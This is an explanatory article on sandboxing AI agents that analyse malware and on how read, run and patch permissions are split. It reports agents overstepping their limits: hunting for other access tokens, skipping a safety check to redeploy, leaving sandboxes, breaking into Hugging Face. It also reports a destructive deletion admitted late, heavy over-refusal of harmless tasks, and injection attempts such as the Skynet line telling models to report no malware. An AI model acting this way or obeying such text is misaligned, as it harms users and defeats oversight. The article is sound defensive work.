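# Sandboxing AI agents that read or run malicious code: separating analysis, execution and production credentials

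## What can go wrong when an AI agent handles malicious code?

Security teams spend much of their time on software that may be hostile. They triage malware, sorting suspicious files as they arrive and working out what each one does and how urgent it is. They look for hidden functions in packages, the ready-made components that programmers download from public registries, and they review code changes that strangers propose to a project. When something turns out to be harmful, somebody has to prepare a fix, such as a patch or a rule that blocks the file elsewhere. Analysts call the suspicious item a sample, whatever its form.

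Teams now hand parts of this work to AI agents. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands or call services over many steps. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop. A program around the model sends it a list of messages that begins with standing instructions and the user's request. The model outputs a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the list, and the model generates its next step from the longer list. An agent that checks a package might repeat this loop dozens of times, opening files, searching for odd network addresses and perhaps running the package's tests.

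Teams usually want the risky steps to happen in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, machines and services the code inside it can reach. Above all, they want to keep credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that give access to a system) out of the sandbox. The most important credentials are those for production, the live systems and data that an organisation and its users depend on.

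An agent that analyzes malicious code is given hostile material deliberately, whereas an ordinary coding agent encounters it by accident. Some of this material now targets agents themselves. Pirch and colleagues cite hundreds of malicious skills that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, documented in February 2026, as the open-source agent OpenClaw was spreading rapidly. A skill is a set of written instructions for an agent, often with programs attached. The text of a malicious skill can mislead the model, and any attached code can take over the machine.

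### Text that misleads the model

Prompt injection is text that an attacker plants in material a model will read, hoping the model will follow it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in the CV to approve it for interview, and the model may follow it. Databases once had a similar weakness, which engineers fixed with queries that keep a user's data separate from the command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, including both the recruiter's instructions and the CV. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

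A sample can contain the same kind of line. Suppose an agent is checking a package whose README, its file of introductory notes, asks automated reviewers to send their configuration files to an outside address. A malware scanner will probably pass the file, because it looks for harmful programs and the request is in plain English. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, the company's May 2026 account of how it confines its own agents, describes how a poisoned README can pass malware checks and go straight into the model's context.

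A sandbox offers only partial protection. A misled agent can still use the tools it was deliberately given, and if one of them can send data out, the sandbox will not stop the data from leaving. An attacker can also do damage without crossing any sandbox boundary, by planting a sentence that persuades the agent to report the sample as harmless. Real malware samples containing text addressed to the model have already turned up.

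Developers have improved their defences against malicious instructions in text. Anthropic reports that on one public benchmark, attackers succeeded against its model Claude Opus 4.7 in roughly 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try a hundred times. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a later test of Anthropic's programming agent in a mode where a second model reviews actions before they run. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three newer Claude models in this mode. Attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of OpenAI's own agent. However, the attacks were tuned against the older Opus 4.7, so the newer models did not face an attacker who adapted to them, as a malware author with enough time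 can.

### Code that takes over the machine

An attacker's code can run without the model doing anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws in Claude Code, its programming agent, that let an attacker's code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, a developer copies a stranger's repository to review a proposed change. The repository contains a settings file with a hook, a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point. Claude Code read project settings at startup, before asking the developer whether to trust the folder, so it ran the attacker's command. This happened before the model had read anything, so even a model immune to every prompt injection would not have prevented it. Anthropic fixed the flaw by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the trust prompt before it reads or runs project settings.

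Even if the model reads the text first, the text may contain nothing suspicious. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) welcomed the Trajectory Labs result but wanted more independent confirmation, and described a case that worried him. A package's instructions include steps to fetch some model files with a small helper program and then run the tests, as the setup notes of many honest projects do. The helper is a malicious package that sends out all the data it can find. Defences against injection look for instructions that depart from what the user wanted, so they may miss these, which appear to serve the user's request to run the tests.

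An agent application can inspect a command before it starts, but cannot see or control other programs that the command launches, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. The guidance therefore recommends that the operating system enforce the limits, because operating-system rules cover every process in the sandbox, however it started.

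Teams that confuse the two attacks tend to adopt one defence and assume it covers both. As Anthropic notes, the usual precautions with third-party software, such as pinning the version, verifying the signature and reading the source, address the code but not the text.

### An agent that nobody attacked

An agent can also cause harm when it is only trying to finish its task. Karakun (2026) published a developer's account of a routine maintenance job in which Claude emptied the main branches of two projects, the copies that everyone else builds on. Its first attempt at a repair made the damage worse. The deletions removed 151 files from one project and 723 from the other, and Claude restored them all before it admitted the mistake. However, it had not checked whether its changes had triggered anything else. One of the faulty changes had started a deployment to production, which was stopped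 only because the build failed.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents from the company's internal log. One agent met a login error and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens, which might have been meant for a different task. Another retried a deployment that a safety check had blocked, using an option that skips the check. Anthropic distinguishes this overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, where the agent wrongly assumes a shared resource is its own. The model that reviews actions in auto mode is only a partial remedy. In the article's evaluation, it let through 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions.

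In Anthropic's experience, more capable models make fewer obvious errors but are also better at finding routes that nobody thought to forbid. The company has seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task. OpenAI's agents went much further in July 2026, when they broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. This habit seems bad for malware analysis, where the analyst deliberately blocks the network and withholds passwords, because an agent determined to finish may treat these restrictions as faults to work around.

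Anthropic's account of May 2026 sorts the risks by where they begin:

- **User misuse:** a person directs the agent to do harm, through malice or through carelessness, for instance by asking it to bypass a tiresome check.
- **Model misbehaviour:** the agent takes a harmful action that nobody asked for, as in the maintenance job above.
- **External attackers:** somebody reaches the agent through its files, tools or network. Hostile text and hostile code both belong here.

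The categories listed above can overlap. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic who was testing the company's defences sent an employee a friendly request to run a ready-made prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The attack came from outside, but it looked like the user's own request, so the model had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing connection. Those two limits work equally well against a careless user or an overeager agent.

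### Least privilege, ambient authority and the confused deputy

The reasoning behind such limits is older than AI agents. In their 1975 tutorial paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing them. They also set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should "operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (reprinted in Levchenko, *Principles*, 2017). The principle mainly limits the damage that an accident or error can do. For example, an agent that only has to describe a file does not need permission to change the company's code.

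On most computers, a program gets its access from the account it runs under. To open a file, it gives the file's name and shows no credential, and the attempt succeeds or fails according to that account's permissions. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, calls this ambient authority, meaning authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". According to NVIDIA, coding agents run with the same permissions as their user, on machines that often hold access tokens and keys to other systems. If an analyst starts an agent on such a machine and the agent runs a malware sample, the sample has the analyst's access too.

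In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.1, with ten runs for each condition. The agent behaved unsafely in every run when secrets were left in the environment variables, the settings a program inherits when it starts, and in none once the secrets were removed. Filtering hostile instructions out of repository files cut unsafe runs only from 90% to 50%. The samples were small and the scenarios artificial, and Goel doesn't claim otherwise. The zero was also almost certain in advance, which is the appeal of removing secrets, because an absent secret cannot leak whatever the model decides.

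Even with secrets removed from its own machine, an agent may still be able to use production credentials indirectly. Goel also describes agents that run in a sandbox but can start an automated build-and-release pipeline that holds production credentials. This gives the agent indirect access that nobody meant to give it. In the Karakun case, a code change was enough to start a deployment.

Ambient authority does most harm in a program that serves more than one party. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler had permission to write in its home directory so that it could save usage statistics there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because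 the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

No component had malfunctioned. The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own permission, and could not specify which one applied to each file. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. The user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to the billing file would not have had a capability for it.

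An agent analysing a sample is the same sort of deputy. It holds the analyst's authority while it reads text written by the malware's author. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because he thinks their problem, unlike the one Hardy described, has no cure. He advises assuming that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. With malware, that party is the person who wrote it, and no company would grant that person any privileges. Applied strictly, the rule lets an agent read a sample and report on it but not run it or change the code that needs the fix, so somebody or something else must hold those powers.

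Anthropic divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the possible damage has grown as companies give agents more access. The lower likelihood is less reassuring for a team that handles malware than for most, because many of its samples come from people trying to cause a failure. Such a team does better to assume that an attacker already has full control of the agent or its machine, and to check what that attacker could reach under each setup.

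## How should permission to read, run and prepare changes be divided?

Under least privilege, a team decides in advance what each part of the job needs and grants nothing more. Read permission lets an agent inspect a sample and report on it, without running it or changing anything. Execute permission lets a disposable sandbox run the sample. Prepare-change permission allows writing a proposed change, such as a patch, and apply permission allows putting that change into production. An agent can read samples and prepare changes, but no agent should be able to apply them.

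| Permission | May see | May run | May contact | May write | Credentials | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read (first agent) | The sample, as data; the analyst's question | Inspection tools, never the sample | The model only | Its own notes and report | None | A form with fixed fields; a free-text report for a person |
| Execute (disposable machine) | The sample; fake files and keys | The sample | A simulated internet | Its own temporary disk | Fake ones only | A record of behaviour, made from outside the machine |
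| Prepare-change (second agent) | The company's code; the fixed fields | Editing tools; the company's own tests | The model only | A working copy of the code | None | A proposed patch and test results |
| Apply (ordinary program, no model) | The patch; the approval | Fixed deployment steps | The production systems concerned | The approved patch only | One narrow production credential | "Applied" or "refused", for the log |

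Each sandbox should refuse anything that its row does not list. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this approach in 1975 as "fail-safe defaults", in the pages that Levchenko reprints. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, the system refuses a legitimate request and somebody soon notices, whereas a forgotten prohibition allows too much and may go unnoticed in normal use.

Both agents need a language model, which usually runs on another company's servers. The agent's loop, the program that calls the model, can run outside the sandbox, so the sandbox needs no network connection. Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, at first ran its loop inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), and the product became unusable whenever that machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the loop out and left code execution inside. It reports little effect on security,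 because the virtual machine still limits the files and network that the code can reach.

The program that controls the sandbox from outside should not be able to exempt commands from it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command. Anthropic warns that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

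### A package that may steal keys

Suppose a company's software uses an open-source package that formats dates. Version 3.1.4 has worked for months. Soon after version 3.1.5 comes out, a monitoring tool reports that a test machine with the new version opened a file of access keys. The investigation then has six steps, each of which passes on a limited set of data.

1. A small program downloads both versions without installing them and puts them in a store. It computes a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The reading agent receives read-only copies of the two files and a question that the analyst typed.

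2. The reading agent compares the versions and finds a new, scrambled file that runs during installation. It fills in a form with the hash, a verdict from a short list (harmless, suspicious, harmful or unclear) and yes-or-no answers to set questions. It can also write a longer report in free text, but only the analyst receives it.

3. The reading agent may ask for a particular kind of run, such as loading the package or running its tests. It sends only the hash and a choice from a menu. The disposable machine fetches the package from the store by its hash, so the agent cannot swap in another file. The machine always does a standard installation run too, whatever the agent's verdict.

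4. Software outside the disposable machine records which files the package opens, which programs it starts and which addresses it tries to contact. The package's author chose many of those names, and even a file name can contain an instruction to a model. A small converter therefore passes on only yes-or-no answers and counts. In this case, the package opened the fake keys and tried three times to send data out. The full log goes to the analyst.

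5. An ordinary program combines both sets of answers into a task for the preparing agent. It takes the package's name and last approved version from the company's own records, not from the sample. The preparing agent receives this task, the company's code and a copy of the approved packages. It edits the dependency files, which list the packages the software needs, to pin version 3.1.4, and then runs the company's tests.

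6. The preparing agent hands over a patch, which is a few changed lines in a standard text format, along with the test results. The apply system checks that the patch touches only the dependency files and that the hash of version 3.1.4 matches the approved one. Once a person has approved the patch, the system applies it with its own credential and logs the outcome.

A simple script could make this edit. An agent becomes useful if the company's code already relies on something new in version 3.1.5 and needs rewriting to work with 3.1.4. Pinning the old version doesn't revoke keys that the package has already stolen. Somebody has to revoke and replace them, and neither agent has permission to do that.

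### What an attacker gains at each stage

If text in the package misleads the reading agent, or a flaw in an inspection tool gives the package's author control of the agent's sandbox, the author can file a false verdict. They can also see the analyst's question and their own package, but they cannot reach the company's code or send anything out. The installation run is a check on the verdict. If a package reported as harmless opens the fake keys, the contradiction is reported to the analyst. Both checks can fail together, though, because the author can write text that reassures the agent and code that behaves well whenever it detects a sandbox.

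The attacker controls the disposable machine from the moment the package runs, but it gives them only fake keys, a simulated network and a disk that the team will delete. To gain more, they have to break out of the machine or find a service that other sandboxes also use, such as a package server. The recording software runs outside the machine because the package could otherwise edit the record of its own behaviour.

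The preparing agent is a more valuable target because it can see the company's source code. The form's fixed fields leave little room for hostile text, but the company's code probably includes third-party components, and an attacker could place hostile text in comments and notes that the agent may read. The attacker could not send the source code out, but could get the agent to write a patch that hides a weakness in a supposed fix. In the example, the apply system would reject such a patch because it changes more than the dependency files. No such simple check exists when a fix has to rewrite the company's own code, so the main defence is the person who reviews the patch.

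An attacker who takes over the apply system can do everything its credential allows, and no later stage can stop them. The team can reduce this risk by keeping the system small, leaving the model out of it and limiting the credential to one project. It can also divide the authority, which Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege. They compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys. If different people hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to open the box. In the example, the reviewer holds one key and the apply system holds the other. This only works if the production systems verify the approval themselves, for instance by checking the reviewer's digital signature, because anyone who controls the apply system can skip a check that runs there.

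### How OpenSSH split one program into two

A precedent for this division is the "protected subsystem", which Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines as a set of procedures and data that other programs can use only through designated entry points. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman applied a similar idea to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to a computer over a network, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003).

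The OpenSSH server used to run with complete control of the machine. It needed this control for a few tasks, such as using the secret key that proves the server's identity, but the same process handled every message from strangers on the internet. A programming error in the message handling could therefore give a stranger control of the machine without a password.

Provos and colleagues split the server into a privileged process, the monitor, and an unprivileged child process that handles all the network traffic. The child runs under an otherwise unused account and can access only an empty folder. When it needs something that requires privilege, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks it against a short table of what is allowed at that stage of the login. At the start, the child may make only two requests, one of which is for a signature. It sends the monitor a hash of the opening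 exchange and receives the signed result, but never the secret key. It may then request a check that the user name is valid, and only after that may it submit a password. If the child makes a request that is not allowed at that stage, the monitor shuts down.

After the split, 67.7% of the code, including outside libraries, ran without special privilege. The change altered about 950 of 44,000 existing lines and added around 3,000 new ones, and login time was practically unchanged. Provos and colleagues also reviewed five known flaws in OpenSSH and a library it used, and concluded that the split would have contained all of them. This is the designers' own assessment, and it assumes the underlying operating system has no exploitable flaws. They also point out that an attacker who controls the child can still attack the monitor through the child's requests, so the monitor's checks need careful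 auditing.

In the package example, the reading agent resembles the child, because it handles the strangers' material, and the apply system resembles the monitor. But the monitor can check whether a password is right and whether a request comes at the right moment, while the apply system can check only that a patch stays within the permitted files, not that a rewritten function is safe. A misled agent may send a well-formed request for the wrong change. The apply system therefore needs the fixed fields, the file limits and the human approval, where OpenSSH could rely on a table of allowed requests.

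Many current agents lack even the basic split. Pirch and colleagues examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. All four put trusted and untrusted data into the same model context, and controlled file access at the same privilege level they used to process incoming material. The researchers suggest giving each use of a tool its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit channels in and out.

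### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the data and send it out. Checking for this combination is a quick test of whether an agent has a dangerous mix of permissions.

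Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* builds on this idea and on a similar policy for Chromium, the open-source browser project. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. Meta says an agent should have no more than two of them within a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, treats the Rule of Two as a generalisation of Willison's idea. The main addition is changing state, which covers harm such as deleting files or altering code. According to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*, if a task needs all three properties, the agent should work under supervision, such as human approval.

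The table below shows the permissions in the package example. Willison's rule covers the first three columns, while Meta's rule counts the last two as one property.

| Stage | Handles untrusted material | Reaches private data or sensitive systems | Sends data out | Changes state outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Yes | No | No | No |
| Execute | Yes | No | No, if the network is simulated | No |
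| Prepare-change | Indirectly | Yes | No | No, it only proposes |
| Apply | Indirectly, through the patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No agent here breaks either rule. Both rules also help when somebody proposes an exception. If an analyst lets the disposable machine contact the real internet to see what the package downloads next, the machine will have two of the three properties, so keeping private data off it becomes even more important.

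The lethal trifecta is a rule about data theft, but much of the harm in malware analysis takes other forms. An agent can call a harmful package harmless or write a weakness into a patch without leaking any data.

Meta's rule covers more, but staying within it does not make an agent safe. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a web page about the rule, describes a diagram that labels every combination of two of the three properties "Safe". Suppose an agent has no access to private data but can read a suspicious package and publish changes to an open-source project. It has only two properties, yet the package's author could use it to put harmful code into software that thousands of people install. Meta itself promises only to avoid the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection.

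A system can also break the rule even when every agent in it follows the rule. If the reading agent passed its free-text report to the preparing agent, and an automatic process applied the resulting patch, an instruction hidden in the package could reach production. According to Anthropic, an agent that handles untrusted content can protect a main agent by returning structured facts instead of raw text, but an attacker gains a new way in if the main agent trusts those results more because they came from another agent. The word "indirectly" in the table above marks where an attack could pass between agents, so a team should apply the rules to the whole chain as well as to each agent.

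Meta calls for human approval when a task needs all three properties, but approval also has limits. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. In the package example, a person makes one approval decision, at the end, on a patch of a few lines.

### A three-tier alternative

*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the software that surrounds agents, describes a permission model with three tiers. The read-only tier covers browsing code, static inspection and reading logs. The sandbox-edit tier covers writing patches, running tests and temporarily installing packages, all in an isolated workspace. The full-access tier covers network access, credentials, deployment and destructive operations, and a person must approve these actions.

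This arrangement suits ordinary programming, where an agent edits the company's code and runs it to test the edit. It works less well for handling malware because sandbox-edit puts running and editing in the same workspace. A suspicious package running there could read the company's code, alter the patch after the agent had written it, or fake a successful test. The four-way division therefore splits the sandbox-edit tier in two.

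The models also differ in what human approval allows. In the three-tier model, approval can let an agent use credentials and deploy. With a separate apply system, approval releases one particular patch and the agent never gets the credential, so a misled agent cannot use the approval for something else.

Fu and colleagues also recommend that an agent's plan state, before work begins, which files the agent may edit and which checks the result must pass. The apply system's rule about dependency files is a strict version of this. The rule is stronger if the team writes it, because a misled agent could loosen the limits in a plan it wrote itself.

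### Why not use one well-sealed sandbox?

A team could instead let a single agent read the sample, run it and write the patch in one sandbox with no credentials or network. A person would still have to approve the result. This design is easier to build, and the agent keeps everything it has learned. If it notices while reading that the package steals keys only when a certain setting is present, it can turn on the setting, run the package again and write a fix that takes the result into account. In the divided design, the form may have no field for that discovery, so the analyst would have to find it in the free-text report.

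There is also a security argument for the single sandbox. Saltzer and Schroeder advise keeping protection mechanisms as small and simple as possible. The divided design needs a store, a converter, forms and an apply system, and the team would probably write much of this itself. Anthropic found that the components it had built were the weakest part of its defences, while established sandboxing tools held up. Pirch and colleagues observe that NemoClaw, one of the four agents they examined, addresses most of their concerns about sandboxing by running the whole agent in a sandbox.

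Wang and Zheng (2026) argue in *Sandlock* that confining one sandbox cannot break the lethal trifecta, because a legitimate task often needs all three parts. They propose splitting the task into a chain of stages with different limits, so that no stage both reads untrusted content and has network access. Data passes between stages only through explicit channels. Sandlock, their Linux tool, starts a sandboxed process in about 6 milliseconds, compared with about 300 for the container system Docker on their machine, so splitting a task into stages need not make it slow. But these speed measurements come from the tool's developers and are little evidence of how well the separation resists an attack. The design also depends on a sound operating-system kernel (the core that controls the machine), so a team running live malware would want a stronger boundary around the execute stage.

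The argument from the trifecta is weaker against a sandbox with no network access at all, since only the patch and the report can leave. Tampering is the more serious problem. In a single sandbox, the malware runs next to the company's code, and the agent writes the fix with the attacker's text still in its context. Removing network access keeps secrets in, but the malware's author may still have influenced the patch the reviewer receives, through both the text and the code.

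One sandbox is reasonable when its only output is a report for a person and it contains none of the company's code. When the agent also has to prepare a fix, the most valuable single division is between the sample and the company's code. A small team could have one agent read and run samples in a throwaway sandbox and a second agent write the fix from a short form in a separate sandbox. This keeps most of the context the analysis needs and leaves the team only one converter to build and audit.

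## Can an agent read malware safely without running it?

An agent with read permission performs static analysis, which means examining a sample without intending to run it. Code that never runs cannot steal anything, but the sample's text still reaches the model, and a crafted file can sometimes take over the tool that opens it. The analyst also has to decide how far to trust the agent's verdict. In Microsoft's tests of such an agent, a "malicious" verdict was usually right, but a "benign" verdict on a difficult file was very weak evidence that the file was safe.

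### How Project Ire examines a file

Microsoft unveiled Project Ire, a prototype agent that classifies software as malicious or benign, on 5 August 2025, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils AI agent that can autonomously detect malware* (2025). The agent receives a file without any information about its origin or purpose. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes how the work then proceeds:

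1. In the triage step, automated tools identify the file's type and structure and mark the parts that deserve a closer look.
2. Two analysis frameworks, angr and Ghidra, reconstruct the control flow, a map of which pieces of code can run after which. The agent uses this map to guide the rest of the analysis.
3. The model works through the important functions one at a time. It calls tools such as decompilers, which turn machine code back into something a programmer can read, and summarises what each function does.
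4. Each result goes into a "chain of evidence", a log that lets a person check how the agent reached its conclusion.
5. A validator tool compares the claims in the agent's report with this log. It also draws on statements from Microsoft's own malware experts.
6. The agent writes its final report and gives a verdict.

In an example from Microsoft, the agent was examining a program that shuts down antivirus software and mistook one function for a defence against debugging. The validator marked that claim as unsupported, and Microsoft later corrected the decompiler rules behind the error. This kind of check catches claims that go beyond the evidence. It is much less useful for catching omissions, because if the agent never examined a harmful function, the log contains nothing about it to compare.

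### What a "benign" verdict is worth

Microsoft reported two tests of Project Ire in 2025. One used Windows drivers, programs that often run with deep access to the operating system. The benign drivers came from Windows Update and the malicious ones from a public database of drivers that attackers use. Project Ire found 83% of the malicious drivers (its recall) and wrongly flagged 2% of the benign ones. Of the drivers it called malicious, 98% were malicious (its precision).

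The other test used nearly 4,000 hard files that Microsoft's automated systems could not classify and that were due to go to human experts. Here precision was 0.89 and recall only 0.26, with a false positive rate of 4%. Microsoft does not define that last figure. If it means the share of benign files that the agent flagged, as the 2% does in the driver test, the other numbers follow. Take 4,000 files and let M be the number of malicious ones:

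- The agent flags 0.26 × M malicious files.
- Those make up 89% of everything it flags, so it also flags 0.26 × M × 0.11 / 0.89, or about 0.032 × M, benign files.
- If these are 4% of all benign files, the number of benign files is 0.032 × M / 0.04, or about 0.80 × M.
- M plus 0.80 × M equals 4,000, so M is about 2,220.

| | Flagged as malicious | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files | 580 | 1,640 | 2,220 |
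| Benign files | 70 | 1,710 | 1,780 |
| Total | 650 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

On this reading, 1,640 of the 3,350 files that the agent did not flag (49%) were malicious. Rounding in the published figures could put the share anywhere from about 44% to 54%. The assumption about the 4% seems sound, because if the 4% were a share of all the files, the other two figures would imply nearly 5,000 malicious files, more than the test contained.

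About 55% of the files were malicious. A "benign" verdict lowered the chance that a file was malware only to 49%, while a "malicious" verdict raised it to 89%. The verdicts are therefore useful for deciding what to block or investigate first, but a "benign" verdict is never sufficient grounds for relaxing safeguards, for instance by letting a package skip its test run or be installed on a machine that holds credentials. "Benign" verdicts were more reliable in the driver test, but about one in six of the drivers that the agent passed was still malicious.

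These shares depend on the proportion of files that are malicious. If only 1% were malicious, an agent with the same recall and false positive rate would pass very few malicious files, because there would be few to pass, but only about 6% of its alarms would be genuine.

The tests are more than a year old, and today's models might well do better. Microsoft's later account, *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen*, describes a single file and gives no new precision or recall figures. LOTUSLITE is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder lasting access to a machine. When Microsoft picked up this variant on 28 May 2026, one of 72 security products on VirusTotal recognised it. Project Ire correctly called it malicious in one run, reading it only with decompiler-based tools. However, Microsoft had found the file by searching for samples that behaved like LOTUSLITE, so the case doesn't show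 how often the agent misses malware.

The same file contained misleading names. One suggested that a function handled a network driver, when the function actually made the malware restart at each login. Project Ire flagged the name as suspicious but did not report that the program intercepted network traffic. The file also named a known hacking group in plain text, and Microsoft warns that a string like this could bias a model's verdict.

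### Samples that address the model

Some malware authors now write text for the AI models that analyze their code. In June 2025, Check Point Research's *In the Wild* described a sample that its author called Skynet. In the code, the author told models to forget their instructions and report that they had found no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with their analysis. The program seemed half-finished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included the text.

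A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more elaborate attempt in a data-stealing program for Apple computers. The researchers attribute it with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages that imitate the format an analysis program might use to pass material to its model. The messages report problems such as expired access tokens, full disks and failed operations. SentinelLABS thinks they are meant to make the agent abandon, shorten or refuse the analysis.

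Skynet's passage failed against the only two models Check Point tested, both from 2025. SentinelLABS reports no test of Gaslight's messages on any model. The two cases show that malware authors are trying to influence AI analysts, but neither provides evidence that a sample fooled a working system. SentinelLABS also mentions similar attempts in two other pieces of malware, one of them aimed at Claude Code.

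Gaslight's approach suggests a different weakness from Skynet's. If the team's system lets unexamined files through, an attacker who cannot get a false "benign" verdict may only need to prevent a verdict. This could be easier with models that refuse readily. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in a test built around prompt injection, even when no attack was present. They suspect the model recognised features of the test and became cautious. A sample full of warning signs might have a similar effect, although nobody has shown this for Gaslight.

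The system should treat a refusal, a crash or an unfinished report as "unclear" and send the file to a person. A false message about an expired token could also prompt an agent to search for other credentials, as one of Anthropic's agents did after a login error. That search finds nothing if the sandbox contains no credentials.

### When reading turns into running

To inspect a file, a tool must first parse it, which means working out the file's structure from the raw data. If the tool has a bug, a deliberately malformed file may be able to take control of it, as a stranger's message could with the old OpenSSH server. Any service that automatically opens files from strangers runs this risk, including the workers that process datasets at Hugging Face.

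A tool can also run a sample's code while working as designed. Many source code analysers look for a settings file in the project folder, and some let that file load extra code. If the project folder is the sample, its author can use the settings file to make the analyser run code from the sample.

This happened at CodeRabbit, a service that uses AI to review code changes. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes a test by Amiet and his colleagues at Kudelski Security in January 2025. RuboCop, one of the static analysers that CodeRabbit could run on submitted changes, took its settings from the submitted files and loaded the researchers' code. It was running on a production server whose environment variables held passwords and keys, including the private key of CodeRabbit's GitHub app.

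More than 80,000 GitHub accounts and organisations had installed the app, and the key gave read and write access to the code they had shared with it. Amiet puts the total at a million repositories, a figure he took from CodeRabbit's website. He notes that it probably includes repositories on other hosting platforms, so the GitHub key may have given access to fewer.

CodeRabbit's model flagged a critical security risk in its review comment, but the code was already running on the company's server.

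CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company normally ran its analysis tools in a sandbox but had left one of them, RuboCop, outside it by mistake. CodeRabbit disabled RuboCop within an hour of the report, replaced the exposed credentials within three hours and moved the tool into the sandbox within twelve. It then added automatic checks to stop anyone from deploying a service outside the sandbox. CodeRabbit found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data.

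Amiet considers it practically impossible to prevent every such tool from running a stranger's code, since each new tool or update may add another way to run it. He recommends assuming that it will happen, and running the tools in isolation with no inherited environment variables and, where possible, no network. A team analysing malware should therefore build the reading sandbox as if the sample will run there, even if the agent has permission only to read it. The team should also supply its own settings for the analysers and ignore any that come with the sample.

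### Limiting what the reader can do and report

Isolation protects the machine from the sample's code, but the model can still pass on a harmful instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes as a general rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted material, that material must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

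The strictest way to follow this rule is to give the reading model no tools and no secrets. An ordinary program unpacks and decompiles the sample in the sandbox, then sends the resulting text to a model that can only answer questions about it. The worst a misled model can do is give a wrong answer. Project Ire lets its model choose which function to examine next, but this design does not. Giving the model inspection tools is a reasonable compromise if those tools remain harmless even when the sample's author controls their use.

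The report also needs limits, because other programs and agents will act on it. The simplest limits are fixed fields, like those in the package example, as long as an ordinary program rejects any answer that does not fit. Names and descriptions are harder to restrict. For an agent that writes software, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest converting outside documentation into a strict format that, for example, limits function names to 30 characters. They think a hostile instruction is unlikely to survive this conversion, which is a weaker guarantee than a yes-or-no field provides.

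Dividing the reading among several models also helps. In the map-reduce pattern, a separate model examines each item and returns a fixed answer, and a later step combines the answers. A team could assign one model to each file in a package, so that a sentence in the README cannot affect the verdict on the installation script. However, the models might miss behaviour that is only apparent when two files are read together.

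Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns altogether. The table applies them to a suspicious package.

| Pattern | How it could work for a package | What hostile text could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns the analyst's request into one of a few preset commands and never sees the results | Mislead the person who reads the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes the list of steps before any tool opens the package | Change the data that passes between the steps |
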